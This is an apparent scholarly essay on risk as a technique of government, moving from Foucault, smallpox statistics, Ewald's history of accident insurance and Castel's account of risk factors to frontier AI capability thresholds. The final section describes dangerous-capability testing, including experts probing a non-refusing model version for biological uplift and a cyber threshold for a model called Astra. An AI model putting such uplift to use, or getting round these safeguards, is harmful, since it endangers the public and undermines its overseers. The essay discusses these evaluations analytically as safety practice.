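# Risk as a Technique of Government: Insurance, Audit and the Regulation of AI

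## Government, population and risk

Governmentality is the French philosopher Michel Foucault's name for the ways of thinking and acting by which authorities shape the conduct of people and populations. He introduced the term in 1978, in lectures at the Collège de France. Sociologists, criminologists and legal scholars have since used it to study prisons, welfare, medicine, insurance and accounting. Much of their work treats risk as a technique of government, meaning a practical device, like a tax form or a school timetable, that some people use to influence what others do.

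Such techniques have recently been applied to artificial intelligence. Legislators sort AI systems into risk classes, and researchers publish probabilities of an AI catastrophe. An AI catastrophe means mass death, a lasting loss of human control, or harm on a similar scale, caused at least partly by an AI system. Many of the rules and estimates concern frontier AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models.

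### The conduct of conduct

Foucault went back to an older sense of "government", wider than the everyday one of ministers and their departments. *The Foucault Effect* (Burchell, Gordon and Miller, 1991) collects two of his lectures and studies by his associates. In its introduction, Colin Gordon gives Foucault's short definition of government as "the conduct of conduct", meaning any activity that aims to shape, guide or affect how people behave. In this sense a teacher governs pupils, an abbot governs monks, and someone who keeps to a diet governs himself.

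The lecture "Governmentality", which Burchell and colleagues reprint, contrasts this activity with the command of a sovereign. Foucault works from a minor treatise of 1567 by Guillaume de La Perrière, who defined government as "the right disposition of things, arranged so as to lead to a convenient end". A sovereign rules a territory and its subjects through law. Jurists of the period said that the sovereign's law served "the common good", but Foucault argues that by this they mostly meant that everybody obeys the law, which makes the aim circular. La Perrière's governor has many aims, which vary with what he governs, such as more wealth, enough food and a growing number of inhabitants. He uses whatever tactics achieve them, and law is one of several. Writers of such treatises often compared the state to a ship, whose captain has to deal with sailors, cargo, rocks and weather, not all of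 which he can command.

Government in this sense requires people who could act otherwise. Gordon cites a 1982 essay in which Foucault defined power as action on the actions of others and distinguished it from physical force. A jailer who offers a prisoner a shorter sentence for good behaviour is governing him, whereas chaining him to the wall is force.

Discipline differs from both command and the management of populations. Foucault illustrates the difference with theft in *Security, Territory, Population*, his lecture course of 1977–78. He begins with the legal mechanism, which divides acts into the permitted and the forbidden. A law prohibits stealing and sets a penalty such as hanging or a fine. Discipline keeps this law but adds inspection before the crime and prison afterwards, where the thief does compulsory work and undergoes moral training. It works on individuals, breaking their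 behaviour into parts and training them towards a model fixed in advance, as a sergeant teaches recruits the best way to load a rifle. Those who cannot match the model count as abnormal.

In the third version, the law, the police and the prison remain, but officials now ask what the average rate of theft is in a town or social class, and whether it rises in a famine. They also ask what thefts cost, what it costs to repress them, and whether it would be cheaper to put up with a few more. They aim to hold theft near a tolerable average. Foucault calls arrangements of this kind apparatuses of security.

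Foucault warned his audience against reading law, discipline and security as successive ages. A judge who hanged a servant for a trivial theft in his master's house was already thinking about how often servants steal. A modern state that manages crime by statistics also passes more criminal law and watches more people than a medieval state did. In Foucault's account, the three mechanisms coexist, and the dominant one changes over time.

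### Smallpox as a matter of rates

Foucault's second series of examples concerns disease. Medieval authorities separated lepers from everyone else by law and ritual. Officials in a plague town divided it into districts, told the inhabitants when they could go out and what they should eat, and sent inspectors into their homes. The response to smallpox in the eighteenth century was different because, from about 1720, European doctors could inoculate healthy people by deliberately giving them a mild case to protect against a worse one. Vaccination began to replace inoculation around 1800.

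According to Foucault, medical theory could not explain why smallpox inoculation worked until Pasteur, in the second half of the nineteenth century. Doctors and administrators accepted it partly because they could count smallpox cases and deaths. A newborn had a two in three chance of catching the disease, and Foucault gives its death rate for the whole population as 1 in 7.782. At these rates, about 6,670 of every 10,000 newborns would catch smallpox at some point and about 1,285 would die of it.

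Once officials had such figures, they could break them down by age, town and occupation. Foucault finds four notions taking shape in this work. A *case* is one instance in a distribution, whereas older physicians had seen disease as belonging to a place and its climate. The *risk* is the chance of illness or death for a person of a given age in a given place. Differences between risks show what counts as a *danger*, such as being under three years old or living in a town. A *crisis* is a runaway increase, in which cases lead to more cases until something checks them. The task of preventive medicine was to bring the worst rates, above all those of small children, down towards the general rate, which would itself fall as a result. The administrators took their norm from the more favourable of the measured rates, whereas discipline begins with a model and measures people against it.

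Government through risk acts on a population, a group known through statistical regularities such as its rates of birth, illness and death. A government cannot set these rates by decree, but it can influence them by changing the conditions in which people live, without watching each person.

What is good for a population may not be good for each of its members. In an essay of 1760, summarised in the notes to Foucault's lectures, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli calculated that general inoculation would gain society several thousand lives. It would also kill some infants, which he thought preferable to smallpox killing adults who had become useful. He concluded that inoculation would always be in the interest of princes if one left aside the individual's point of view. His fellow mathematician d'Alembert attacked the essay at the Academy of Sciences that November. A minister and a mother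 can accept the same figures and still face different decisions, because the minister is considering deaths across the population while the mother is considering the risk to her own child.

### Three questions

Researchers after Foucault turned these lectures into a method. Chantraine and Cauchie (2006), in *Risque(s) et gouvernementalité*, a French article on risk and punishment, describe this school's aim as identifying regimes of government, each of which depends on particular ways of thinking, acting and forming persons. For any practice, one can then ask how it represents what it governs, what techniques it uses, and what kind of person or organisation it presupposes.

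Ways of governing risk differ in how they represent what is governed, which tools they use, and what kind of person they require. In the plague town, officials pictured a space full of bodies, used confinement and inspection, and needed inhabitants who would stay where they were told. With inoculation, the picture was a distribution of cases, the tools were the mortality table and the doctor's lancet, and the person was someone whose chance of death varied with age and address. The same distinctions apply to firms. An insurer who lowers the premium for a factory with sprinklers treats the factory as one of a class of buildings with a known rate of fire, and the discount works only if the owner keeps accounts and responds to prices.

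The method is limited because its three questions do not cover whether a practice succeeds. A reader who wants to know whether inoculation saved lives, for example, has to consult historians of medicine. O'Malley (2008) states in *Governmentality and Risk* that work of this kind concentrates on the plans and programmes of those who govern, and contains little about how widely other people accept them.

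### Risk as a way of ordering events

François Ewald made the school's most typical claim, which is also the one most likely to put newcomers off, in his chapter of the volume edited by Burchell and colleagues: "Nothing is a risk in itself; there is no risk in reality". Mitchell Dean took the sentence as the motto of his chapter *Risk, calculable and incalculable* (1999), in a collection edited by Deborah Lupton, and added that risk is a set of ways of ordering reality and giving it a calculable form.

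Neither of them denies that accidents happen, and Ewald even insists that accidents in a mine or factory recur at a steady rate whatever anybody wishes. In his account, whether such an event is a risk depends on how people treat it. A dead miner's relatives may see a misfortune, and a judge may look for the person at fault. The death becomes a risk only when an actuary enters it in a table with others like it and derives a price.

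If the death rate is steady, part of the risk existed before the actuary measured it, because the deaths occurred with some frequency. But someone has to choose the group in which to count them. A thirty-year-old roofer who smokes and lives in Lille belongs with the roofers, the smokers and the people of Lille, and each group has its own death rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The choice of group depends on its purpose, so an employer's insurer will pick occupation and a health ministry may pick smoking. Ewald's sentence is defensible if it refers to this choice, since the frequencies themselves are discovered. Some tables are still better than others, and an insurer whose table understates deaths will run out of money.

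The German sociologist Ulrich Beck takes the opposing view in *Risk Society* (1986), arguing that modern industry produces real and growing dangers, though social processes shape how people perceive them. Chantraine and Cauchie object that he combines very different things into a single account of the modern age. O'Malley likewise contrasts Beck, who sees risk as a unity, with scholars of governmentality, who study the many forms risk takes and how differently people are governed under each.

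Individual authors have studied several of those forms. Ewald's 1991 chapter described insurance, in which an event counts as a risk when it is calculable, spread over a group and compensable in money. In the same volume, Robert Castel, a sociologist of psychiatry, traced a move from diagnosing dangerous individuals to looking for risk factors, abstract characteristics that correlate with harm. O'Malley, a criminologist and legal scholar, distinguishes government through statistical risk from government through uncertainty, a theme of his *Uncertain Governance and Resilient Subjects* (2013). Dean's 1999 chapter concerns calculability and rejects Beck's idea that some risks are incalculable. Michael Power, who teaches accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that organisations rearrange themselves so that auditors can check them.

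### Expected loss and uncertainty

All of these authors presuppose a little arithmetic. A probability is a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain). It may stand for a frequency, as when one house in a thousand burns down each year, or for somebody's degree of belief about a single event. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss:

expected loss = probability × size of loss

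A house worth $300,000 with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being destroyed by fire each year has an expected loss of $300 a year. Any one owner will lose either nothing or $300,000, but the average is useful to an insurer with 10,000 such houses, who can expect about ten fires and $3 million in claims a year. If the fires are independent, the number of fires will be between about seven and thirteen in most years. The insurer can charge each owner $300 plus costs and stay in business.

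The same calculation applies to deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that inoculation kills one person in 200 and protects the rest completely. Inoculating 10,000 newborns would then cause 50 expected deaths, compared with 1,285 from smallpox without inoculation. This comparison counts every death equally. Bernoulli did not, because he thought an adult's death was a greater loss to society than a child's. People must therefore decide how large a loss is, just as they must decide which group to count it in.

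The American economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved the word "risk" for cases in which the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group because the situation is too nearly unique. His main examples come from business, where a manufacturer must act on an opinion about what customers will want and how production will turn out. The distinction matters in practice because pooling enough risks largely cancels them out, a remedy that is weak or missing for uncertainties.

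Knight hedged the distinction between risk and uncertainty more than people who cite it tend to. He counted a unique case as a risk if somebody could actually calculate its probability, and he accepted that even true uncertainties show some regularity when grouped by almost any similarity. He also observed that a person facing a single decision will often state an opinion as odds and feel about it just as he would about a known chance, so one cannot tell from the number alone which of the two it is.

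An AI catastrophe is an uncertainty in Knight's sense, not a risk. None has happened, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate, and anyone who gives a probability has either borrowed the rate from other kinds of events or stated a degree of belief. Multiplying probability by loss raises a further problem. Knight thought that sensible people hardly ever treat a gamble as wholly isolated, because life brings others of similar size, but he made an exception for a decision on which a person's whole fortune or life depends. An insurer with 10,000 houses can lose ten of them every year and still pay claims, but a society that lost everything in one event would have no later years over which to average the loss.

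## Insurance and the shift from fault to risk

Nineteenth-century French courts treated accidents at work as matters of individual fault, not as losses to be averaged. A miner who lost a hand could usually get compensation from his employer only by proving that the employer was at fault. In 1898 the French parliament gave injured workers a right to compensation at rates fixed in advance, regardless of who was to blame. Ewald's *Insurance and risk* describes the way of thinking that made such a law possible.

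### The judge and the insurer

If a loaded wagon crushes a miner's foot, a judge will ask whether the brake was worn, who should have checked it, and whether the miner was standing somewhere he should not have been. An insurer will ask how many such injuries happen each year among a thousand miners.

In Ewald's account, the judge starts from the damage and looks for the fault behind it, assuming that nothing would have happened if everyone had behaved as they should. The judge therefore treats the accident as an exception, with one victim and one culprit. The insurer needs only the rate of accidents to work out a price, and doesn't have to decide who was to blame.

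The first industrial statistics to show a steady accident rate came from the mines. Ewald quotes O. Keller, who wrote in the proceedings of an international congress on accidents at work (Paris, 1889) that a large group of workers in one occupation has a constant level of accidents from year to year, as if by "a mysterious law". Ewald adds that the rate at a mine stays much the same while workers come and go. He concludes that fault is only one way of looking at an accident, and perhaps not the most useful. He does not conclude that accidents are unavoidable, and an owner who replaces worn brakes should still see the rate fall.

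Statisticians had already found similar regularities in crime, but judges continued to convict thieves. According to Ewald, insurance was harder for the courts to ignore because, like a lawsuit for damages, it compensates for a loss. He told Rabinow and Gandal (1987), in *Risk, Insurance, Society*, that fault and risk are two ways of managing responsibility. When the law treats accidents as risks, an employer still pays, but he is liable because he runs a mine, without anyone having to show that he ran it badly.

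### Calculable, collective and a capital

Risk is calculable, in Ewald's sense, if somebody can estimate its probability. To do this, an insurer needs a table showing how regularly an event has occurred, and the mathematics of probability to turn the table into chances for the coming year. Ewald thinks this separates insurance from a bet or a lottery, but the organiser of a lottery also knows the odds exactly. A clearer difference is that a gambler takes on a new chance of losing money, while a miner who buys insurance pays to be rid of the cost of a danger he or she already faces. Ewald also concedes in a note that insurers were in business before they had proper statistics.

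He calls risk collective because an insurer can use a probability only when it applies to many people. If each worker has a 1% chance per year of an accident that costs 10,000, the expected annual loss per worker is 100. The fair premium, which covers average claims and nothing else, is therefore also 100. A worker who set aside 100 on his own would be 9,900 short if he had the accident.

The standard deviation measures how far results typically fall from their average. For one worker it is

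10,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 995

Now put *n* such workers in a pool. If their accidents are independent, meaning that one makes another neither more nor less likely, good and bad luck partly cancel out. The standard deviation of the average loss per member is then

995 / √*n*

In a pool of 100 workers, the average loss typically differs from the expected loss by about 100, which is as much as the premium itself. In a pool of 10,000, it differs by about 10, or a tenth of the premium.

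Suppose each pool charges each member 120 to leave a margin. The pool with 100 members collects 12,000, enough to pay for one accident, but it will have two or more in about one year in four. Although its members are no safer, the pool with 10,000 collects 1.2 million, enough for 120 accidents, and will have more than that in only about one year in fifty.

Landes (2013), in *The Normative Foundations of (Social) Insurance*, uses a much smaller pool of ten merchants, each with a 10% chance of losing a $1,000 shipment. He says that if each contributes $100, everyone is certain to end up with $900. This is an idealisation with so few ships, because two or more would sink about a quarter of the time. Landes then explains that predictions become reliable as the pool grows. He also mentions moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks once they have cover. If miners grow careless or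 owners stop repairing brakes, the 1% figure is out of date. Losses can also be correlated, as when an explosion injures a whole shift, and a larger pool does much less to even these out.

When these conditions hold, people can govern a group without knowing what will happen to any one member. Nobody can tell which miners will be hurt next year, but a mine owner can budget for injuries as he does for timber and lamp oil, and a parliament can promise compensation knowing roughly what it will cost. If a pool that normally has about 100 accidents a year has 150, the increase is five standard deviations, and an inspector has good reason to look for a cause. An insurer can also charge mines with bad records more, which gives their owners a reason to improve those records.

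In Ewald's account, an insurer treats each member as a fraction of the whole and distinguishes members by their share of the risk. The insurer compares them with one another, whereas a judge compares a defendant with an ideally careful person. Ewald also thinks that insurance leaves its members unusually free, because they mainly have to pay a premium, while a family, guild or trade union educates its members and expects them to follow its rules.

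This is too generous to insurers. Daniel Defert, whose chapter follows Ewald's, writes that life insurance introduced new rules, based on technical knowledge, for supervising how individuals behave. The companies profited when policyholders lived longer under medical supervision. Defert also argues that social insurance displaced the older forms of solidarity that workers had built themselves.

Ewald calls risk a capital because the insurer covers a sum of money, not the injury as the victim experiences it. Money cannot replace a hand or a father, so insurers agree a tariff in advance, with a price for each part of the body. Ewald calls these prices arbitrary in relation to the suffering, but they follow a rule and so need not be unjust.

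Even if insurance pays an injured worker more reliably, it takes away his chance to have a court declare that his employer did wrong. He was at a disadvantage when he sued, but he could seek that judgment. Under insurance, an expert rates his injury using a table of disabilities, and he can dispute only the amount he is paid.

### The law of 1898

*The Birth of Solidarity* (Ewald, 2020) gives the history behind this argument. The book came out in French in 1986 as *L'État providence*, and the English translation follows Ewald's revised 1996 edition.

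Under Article 1382 of the Civil Code of 1804, anyone whose fault caused damage to another person had to repair it. Article 1383 extended the duty to negligence and imprudence. The victim had to prove fault, which might be possible in a small workshop but often was not in a factory full of machines and foremen. According to figures that circulated in the later parliamentary debate, 68% of accidents at work came from unforeseen circumstances and 20% from the worker's own fault, leaving at most 12% for which an employer would have to pay.

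Melinda Cooper, who edited the translation, writes in her introduction that the legal system seemed weighted against workers for most of the century. But Ewald told Rabinow and Gandal that the judgments he collected systematically went against employers. Both may be right, because workers who could not afford to sue do not appear in those judgments.

Large employers had their own solution, patronage. The owner of a mine or steelworks looked after his workers when they were sick, injured or old, often through a relief fund that took deductions from their wages. In return, he expected them not to organise. The steel town of Le Creusot was the model of this system at the World Fair of 1867, but strikes broke out there within three years. In the mines, workers demanded control over the relief funds. In the interview with Rabinow and Gandal, Ewald recalls that Jules Marmottan, president of the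 Bruay mining company, thought taking deductions had been the mistake because it gave workers the illusion that they had rights.

Commercial insurance made things worse in some respects. Companies sold employers cover against lawsuits and then dragged cases from court to court until the injured worker settled for a small sum. Agents toured the industrial districts offering to fight workers' cases for a share of the award. The state opened an accident fund in 1868, but by 1880 it covered only 1,812 people out of more than three million workers. It had based its premiums on mining, one of the most dangerous industries, and its payments were modest compared with the damages a worker hoped to win in court. Ewald notes that employers also saw little point in the fund because it did not reduce their liability. A technique for pooling accidents was therefore already available, but hardly anyone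 used the state's version while the law of fault remained in place.

Parliament debated the problem from 1880 to 1898. The deputy Martin Nadaud first proposed to reverse the burden of proof, so that an employer would pay unless he could show the victim was at fault. Critics pointed to Germany and Switzerland, where a similar rule had led to more lawsuits. In 1882 Félix Faure introduced a bill that dropped the search for fault, on a principle its supporters came to call *professional risk*. The engineer Émile Cheysson defined this as the risk that belongs to a profession "independently of the fault of the workers and the patrons". Faure argued that a business should count accidents among its general costs, as it already counted fires and worn-out equipment.

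The politician Léon Say contrasted the new principle, which he called solidarity, with the Civil Code's principle of responsibility. To assign responsibility, a court has to look for a cause, whereas solidarity requires a rule for sharing the cost among people who benefit from the same activity. Say's argument implied that all of society should help pay for industrial accidents, since all of it benefits from industry.

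In the Teffaine case of 1896, the Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, held that an employer was liable for injuries caused by things in his possession, even without proof of fault. Cooper presents the law of 1898 as parliament's way of preventing the lawsuits that this ruling made more likely.

Under the law of 9 April 1898, workers gave up full damages in cases where they could have proved the employer's fault, and in exchange they could count on being compensated. Employers became liable for accidents whatever the cause, except for intentional and inexcusable faults, but the law limited what each accident would cost them. Its supporters wanted a scale that tied payments to the victim's wages and to how much of his ability to work he had lost, with annuities for widows and children. Senator René Bérenger objected that parliament was passing judgment in advance, with one amount for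 an eye and another for a tooth, and compared the result to the laws of the Visigoths.

The Chamber of Deputies wanted to make insurance compulsory, as in Germany and Austria, but the Senate would not agree. Ewald reports that the Chamber gave way, and that the law protected workers' claims partly through a guarantee fund. Cooper's introduction refers to mandated insurance funds, which suggests a system closer to Germany's than the one Ewald describes. The state became a general insurer only gradually. Laws of 1928 and 1930 covered old age, sickness, maternity, death and disability, and a law of 1946 created a universal system of social security.

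### Insurance as a technology

Ewald calls insurance a "technology" because an actuary can apply the same procedure to ships, harvests and hands. He says it began as an economic and financial technology, developed in response to the Church's ban on lending at interest. A lender could charge for bearing a risk, though not for the loan itself.

Insurance is also a moral technology, because it encourages foresight. A person who insures himself no longer resigns himself to fate. He calculates what his commitments will cost and stays in charge of his affairs even after a misfortune. Insurance is also reparative, because it competes with the courts in compensating people for damage, and its rule is that all members share each member's loss.

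Together, these features make insurance a political technology. People who share a pool need a rule for who pays and who receives, and they can agree on one instead of leaving the outcome to luck. The German economist Lujo Brentano wanted every worker to hold six policies, covering his children, old age, funeral, infirmity, sickness and unemployment. The unemployment policy would also pay the premiums on the other five.

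A worker who pays into a pension for decades needs to know that the fund will still exist when they retire, and nineteenth-century reformers saw the state as the most durable guarantor. Ewald writes that social insurance "is also an insurance against revolutions," because it gives citizens a stake in the state's survival.

Insurance does not by itself determine anyone's politics. Ewald points out that both liberals and socialists had uses for it, and his own career is an example. Cooper relates that Ewald later worked for the French Federation of Insurance Companies and, in the early 2000s, advised the employers' federation Medef in a campaign to cut back social protection. In a 2000 interview, Ewald worried that protective institutions had created too much dependence, an argument from moral hazard that Cooper calls a complete reversal of his earlier critique of liberalism.

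### Other countries and other rights

Ewald told Rabinow and Gandal that a comparative study did not make much sense for the book he was writing, which he saw as a history of political and legal reason. But Germany legislated before France, passing a law on sickness insurance in 1883 and one on accidents at work in 1884, and Ewald says everyone knew the French were going to imitate Germany.

Work on other countries supports him in part. Moses's *The First Modern Risk* also studies accidents at work, comparing Britain, Germany and Italy. The laws she studies treated accidents as inherent in work rather than the result of individual negligence, according to *Julia Moses*, a notice of the book from the American Society for Legal History. Cooper cites the historian John Witt on a similar crisis of fault in the United States. American workers first formed cooperative insurance societies, and managers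 then set up schemes at their firms. Many states passed compensation laws before the Social Security Act of 1935 extended the model to old age and unemployment.

The move from fault to risk was not peculiar to France, although its causes remain open to dispute. Moses emphasises how governments identified and managed social risks through law and administrative practice. *Workplace Accidents as Social Risk*, a chapter on employers and accident insurance, describes social insurance as a political solution to the legal crisis of the civil code, which reformers reached after piecemeal changes to court procedure had failed. Ewald's history includes many such political manoeuvres, but his theory does little to explain them. He calls the shape that insurance takes in a given society its "form", which he says depends on social conditions and on the uses people can imagine for insurance. The term names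 the difference between German compulsion and French liberty, but the reasons for that difference still have to be found in the political history.

His account also leaves people out. Timothy Scott Johnson, who translated the book, notes that it does not mention the French empire or the empire's part in funding the welfare state. Cooper adds that early social insurance treated the white working man with a full-time job as the standard case and gave others partial cover or none. A pool must have limits, and the arithmetic of pooling does not determine whom it should cover.

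Ramaux (2007), in *Quelle théorie pour l'État social*, makes a broader objection. He accepts that risk and insurance help to explain how the social state began, but counts four pillars of that state: social protection, labour law, public services, and economic policies that support employment. Protection against risks covers only part of this, since public schools, for example, do not compensate people for accidents. Ramaux also argues that the language of insurance hides how far the social state is a political construction.

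This second complaint is fair as a criticism of *Insurance and risk*, which ends with societies that see themselves as vast systems of insurance. It is less fair as a criticism of Ewald's history of the 1898 law, where he insists that professional risk had no limits of its own and that parliament had to decide which workers to include and how much to pay them. The first complaint is harder to answer, because Ewald can explain a right to compensation when nobody had done wrong, but a right to schooling would need a different explanation.

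An earlier critic, the socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, thought that insurance failed the poor even as protection. Ewald quotes his remark that security is a commodity that is no cheaper for poor buyers, which made insurance "a new privilege for the rich and a cruel irony for the poor". In the example above, the premium of 100 is a tenth of a labourer's annual income of 1,000 but a hundredth of an engineer's income of 10,000. If the labourer's job is twice as dangerous, his fair premium is 200.

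Ewald argues that extending insurance to as many people as possible "naturally" implies redistribution. Landes disagrees, because insurance that charges each person an actuarial price spreads the losses from bad luck but leaves existing inequalities unchanged. Landes is right about the arithmetic. Charging a labourer less than his expected loss means charging somebody else more, and that choice is political. In 1898 the French parliament made employers pay, though they could still try to recover the cost through lower wages or higher prices.

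## Dangerousness and risk factors

Insurers work from many past accidents, but doctors, social workers and police officers often have to decide about a harm that may never happen. *From dangerousness to risk* (Castel, 1991) describes how this decision changed in French and American psychiatry and social work over about a century. At the start, a psychiatrist examined a patient and judged whether he was dangerous. By the late 1970s, administrators could pick out a family by its recorded characteristics before any social worker had met it. "Risk" in this account has only one of Ewald's three features, a calculation of probabilities, which is meant to prevent the harm. Nobody shares out the losses or compensates for them in money.

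### The paradox of dangerousness

Nineteenth-century psychiatrists called a patient dangerous if they thought him capable of sudden violence. Castel finds this paradoxical, because it places the danger inside the person, while only a future act can prove it. A psychiatrist who makes this diagnosis is claiming that certain symptoms make a particular later act more probable. Three doctors who reported on French asylums in the 1870s extended the suspicion to calm patients, who might become dangerous from one day to the next.

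When in doubt, psychiatrists generally chose to intervene. Castel's explanation is that everyone can see the mistake when a psychiatrist leaves a man free and he kills someone, whereas a man confined needlessly never gets the chance to prove he would have hurt nobody. Court rulings have occasionally exposed needless confinements. After a Supreme Court ruling in 1966, New York had to move nearly a thousand patients out of its hospitals for the criminally insane. The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed these patients and found that most did not go on to be violent.

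Confinement was also too clumsy for a general policy of prevention. Under the French law of 1838, the authorities could send a person to an asylum because of symptoms that people around him had noticed, but psychiatrists still had to diagnose patients one by one. No state could afford to lock up everyone under suspicion. The number of confined patients in France levelled off at around 100,000, which Castel considers very few compared with the number of dangers to be prevented. Psychiatrists had meanwhile begun to diagnose disorders of will and instinct in people who reasoned well, so almost anybody might be dangerous.

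### From patients to populations

The French psychiatrist Bénédict Morel saw a way around this in the mid-nineteenth century. He studied how often mental illness occurred among the poorest people and related the rate to their food, drink and housing. He asked the prefect of a department in Normandy to help him enter families' homes to compile statistics on the causes of lunacy. Officials had earlier reasoned about smallpox in the same way, but Morel had no equivalent of inoculation to lower the rate of mental illness. His remedy was "moral treatment", a therapy for individuals, which in practice he could offer only to people already in asylums.

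Eugenicists did have a technique, sterilisation. They wanted to stop a supposed defect from reaching the next generation, so they did not need to show that a particular person would ever do anything harmful. In 1914 the president of the American Psychiatric Association proposed sterilising the "feeble-minded", habitual criminals and confirmed drunkards, and compared the likely result to ending smallpox by vaccinating everyone. About thirty American states passed sterilisation laws, though Castel says almost all did. He says eugenics retreated because its supporters had mostly failed to show that the traits were hereditary and because the Nazis discredited it morally and politically.

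In the 1960s the American psychiatrist Gerald Caplan proposed that psychiatrists prevent illness by advising legislators and administrators on social conditions. Castel doubts that this could achieve much, because a psychiatrist has no special competence in, say, reforming schools, and other specialists would quickly point this out.

### GAMIN and predetection

In Castel's account, the obstacle disappeared once administrators separated risk from danger. They could then begin with a combination of risk factors instead of a person who seemed threatening. His example is GAMIN, a computerised system for monitoring mothers and infants, which France began to install in 1976.

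Under GAMIN, every infant had three examinations, at a few days, a few months and two years of age. The examiners recorded physical and psychological abnormalities in mother and child, and social facts such as whether the mother was unmarried, a minor or a foreigner. The system then combined otherwise unrelated items, for example that a mother was under seventeen, had been ill and worked on a farm. A file with certain factors, or with enough factors in total, triggered an automatic alert, and a social worker or other specialist visited the family to find out whether there was any real danger.

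Castel calls this *predetection*. It starts without any contact, whereas a guard or nurse has to be near the people they watch, and it does not require anyone to show a symptom. A mother, for example, comes under suspicion because she has characteristics that specialists have defined as risk factors.

Castel warns that because no situation is entirely free of risk, the possible interventions multiply without limit. Planners can always add another risk factor, such as tobacco, diet, traffic or the weather. He mentions a conference about earthquakes on the Côte d'Azur where participants were indignant that the problem had received so little attention. The danger might well be real, he writes, but responding to it could also create a corps of experts, raise the cost of building and make people anxious.

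Some arithmetic shows how far this warning holds. Suppose, for illustration, that a system uses ten factors, that each is present in 10% of families, and that they occur independently. The share of families with at least one factor is then

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Social workers will have to visit about two-thirds of families if one factor is enough to trigger an alert, but only about 7% if three are required. These figures would change with real factors, such as being young and being unmarried, which tend to occur together. Planners can keep adding factors, as Castel feared, but somebody also has to decide how many trigger an alert, and the number of social workers limits how low that cut-off can be.

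In a district with 10,000 families, the stricter rule leads to about 700 visits. If 100 families have a child in danger and the system catches all of them, six visits out of seven will find no child in danger. These false alarms burden the families, but the social workers can count them. Psychiatrists could not count the harmless patients they confined, so a system like GAMIN is easier to correct than the older diagnosis, an advantage that Castel does not discuss.

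In June 1981, a month after a change of government in France, an official commission on computers and civil liberties condemned GAMIN. Castel notes that it objected only to the threat to confidentiality, not to the technology itself.

### Experts and administrators

In the nineteenth century, a psychiatrist who diagnosed a patient usually also took charge of him, sometimes for life. Castel argues that diagnosis has since become separate from treatment. A French law of 1975 on handicapped people, which affected about two million of them, still required specialists to assess each person. But the assessment might lead to a place in a sheltered workshop, where there was nothing medical about the work. Committees on which administrators held a majority made the decisions. Simone Veil, the health minister, told the Senate that in future the handicapped would be those whom the committees recognised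 as such.

Castel also thinks that practitioners have lost their influence over policy. Practitioners had started earlier reforms. French doctors worked out how to run an asylum, presented their case to ministers and eventually obtained the law of 1838. In 1978 reforming psychiatrists in Italy won a law that closed the mental hospitals. They could bargain because the state depended on their knowledge of patients. Once computers store and combine information about patients, a practitioner merely supplies data to a manager, who decides what to do with it.

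Castel describes this subordination as total, but his own evidence does not support that. A specialist still had to confirm or reject each GAMIN alert. Castel also reports that in 1969 President Nixon asked for advice on a proposal to test all American children aged six to eight for violent tendencies. The director of the National Institute of Mental Health replied that the tests were not good enough to be credible.

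### The new penology

Criminologists found a similar change in prisons and parole. *Danger, Crime and Rights* (Foucault and Simon, 2017) records a 1983 conversation at Berkeley between Michel Foucault and Jonathan Simon about dangerousness and psychiatric expertise in criminal trials. In 1992 Simon and Malcolm Feeley published *The New Penology*, which became the best-known account of government by risk factors in criminal justice.

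Feeley and Simon argued that an older penology tried to punish or reform individuals. In the new one, officials sort offenders into groups by risk and try to manage the groups efficiently. Under a policy called selective incapacitation, the length of a sentence depends on the offender's risk profile. Two burglars who committed the same crime may serve very different terms because statistics predict more burglaries from one of them. Success is also judged differently. If many parolees return to prison, a rehabilitation programme has failed, but a programme for controlling high-risk people can present the same figure as proof that it works.

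The people who were supposed to carry out the policy did not always follow it. Mona Lynch (1998), in *Waste Managers?*, observed parole agents in California and found that they still relied on their own intuitions about individual parolees, although their managers wanted them to work more by risk classification. Legislators also kept the older vocabulary. Pratt (2001), in *Dangerosité, risque et technologies du pouvoir*, argues that today's laws on dangerous offenders involve actuarialism, or control through statistical prediction, which has gone largely unnoticed. In these laws, the word "dangerous" names a quality of the person but refers partly to a calculation about a group. Both findings fit Foucault's warning that a new mechanism of power usually joins older ones rather than replacing them.

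### Capability thresholds as diagnosis

Frontier AI developers have a problem much like the psychiatrist's, since they must decide how closely to guard a model to prevent a catastrophe that no model has yet caused. They use capability thresholds, which are levels of measured or suspected ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

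OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes tests of a model that could browse the web and run code. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. Testing this directly would mean asking a novice to make a weapon, so the examiners used substitutes. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the model ten very hard questions about advanced biology as a benign proxy for dangerous work. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for an earlier model, o3. Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could help graduate students considerably, but it also made errors that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

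This procedure resembles a psychiatric examination, in which specialists question one subject at length and infer what might happen elsewhere. OpenAI concluded that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent met the threshold for High capability, but treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI's earlier models had come close to the threshold, and the company reasoned that a series of small improvements could carry a model across it. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a blog post about the decision, reports that the model performed much like o3 on the tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI repeated the precautionary classification in the system card for *GPT-5*, its next main model.

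Castel's point about hidden mistakes also applies here. OpenAI warns that its evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting or further training might bring out more. A low score therefore cannot rule out an ability, and a developer that classifies a harmless model as High may never discover the mistake.

The paradox is weaker where people can safely test the dangerous ability itself. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out this level for its model Astra. OpenAI was still acting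 on suspicion when it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

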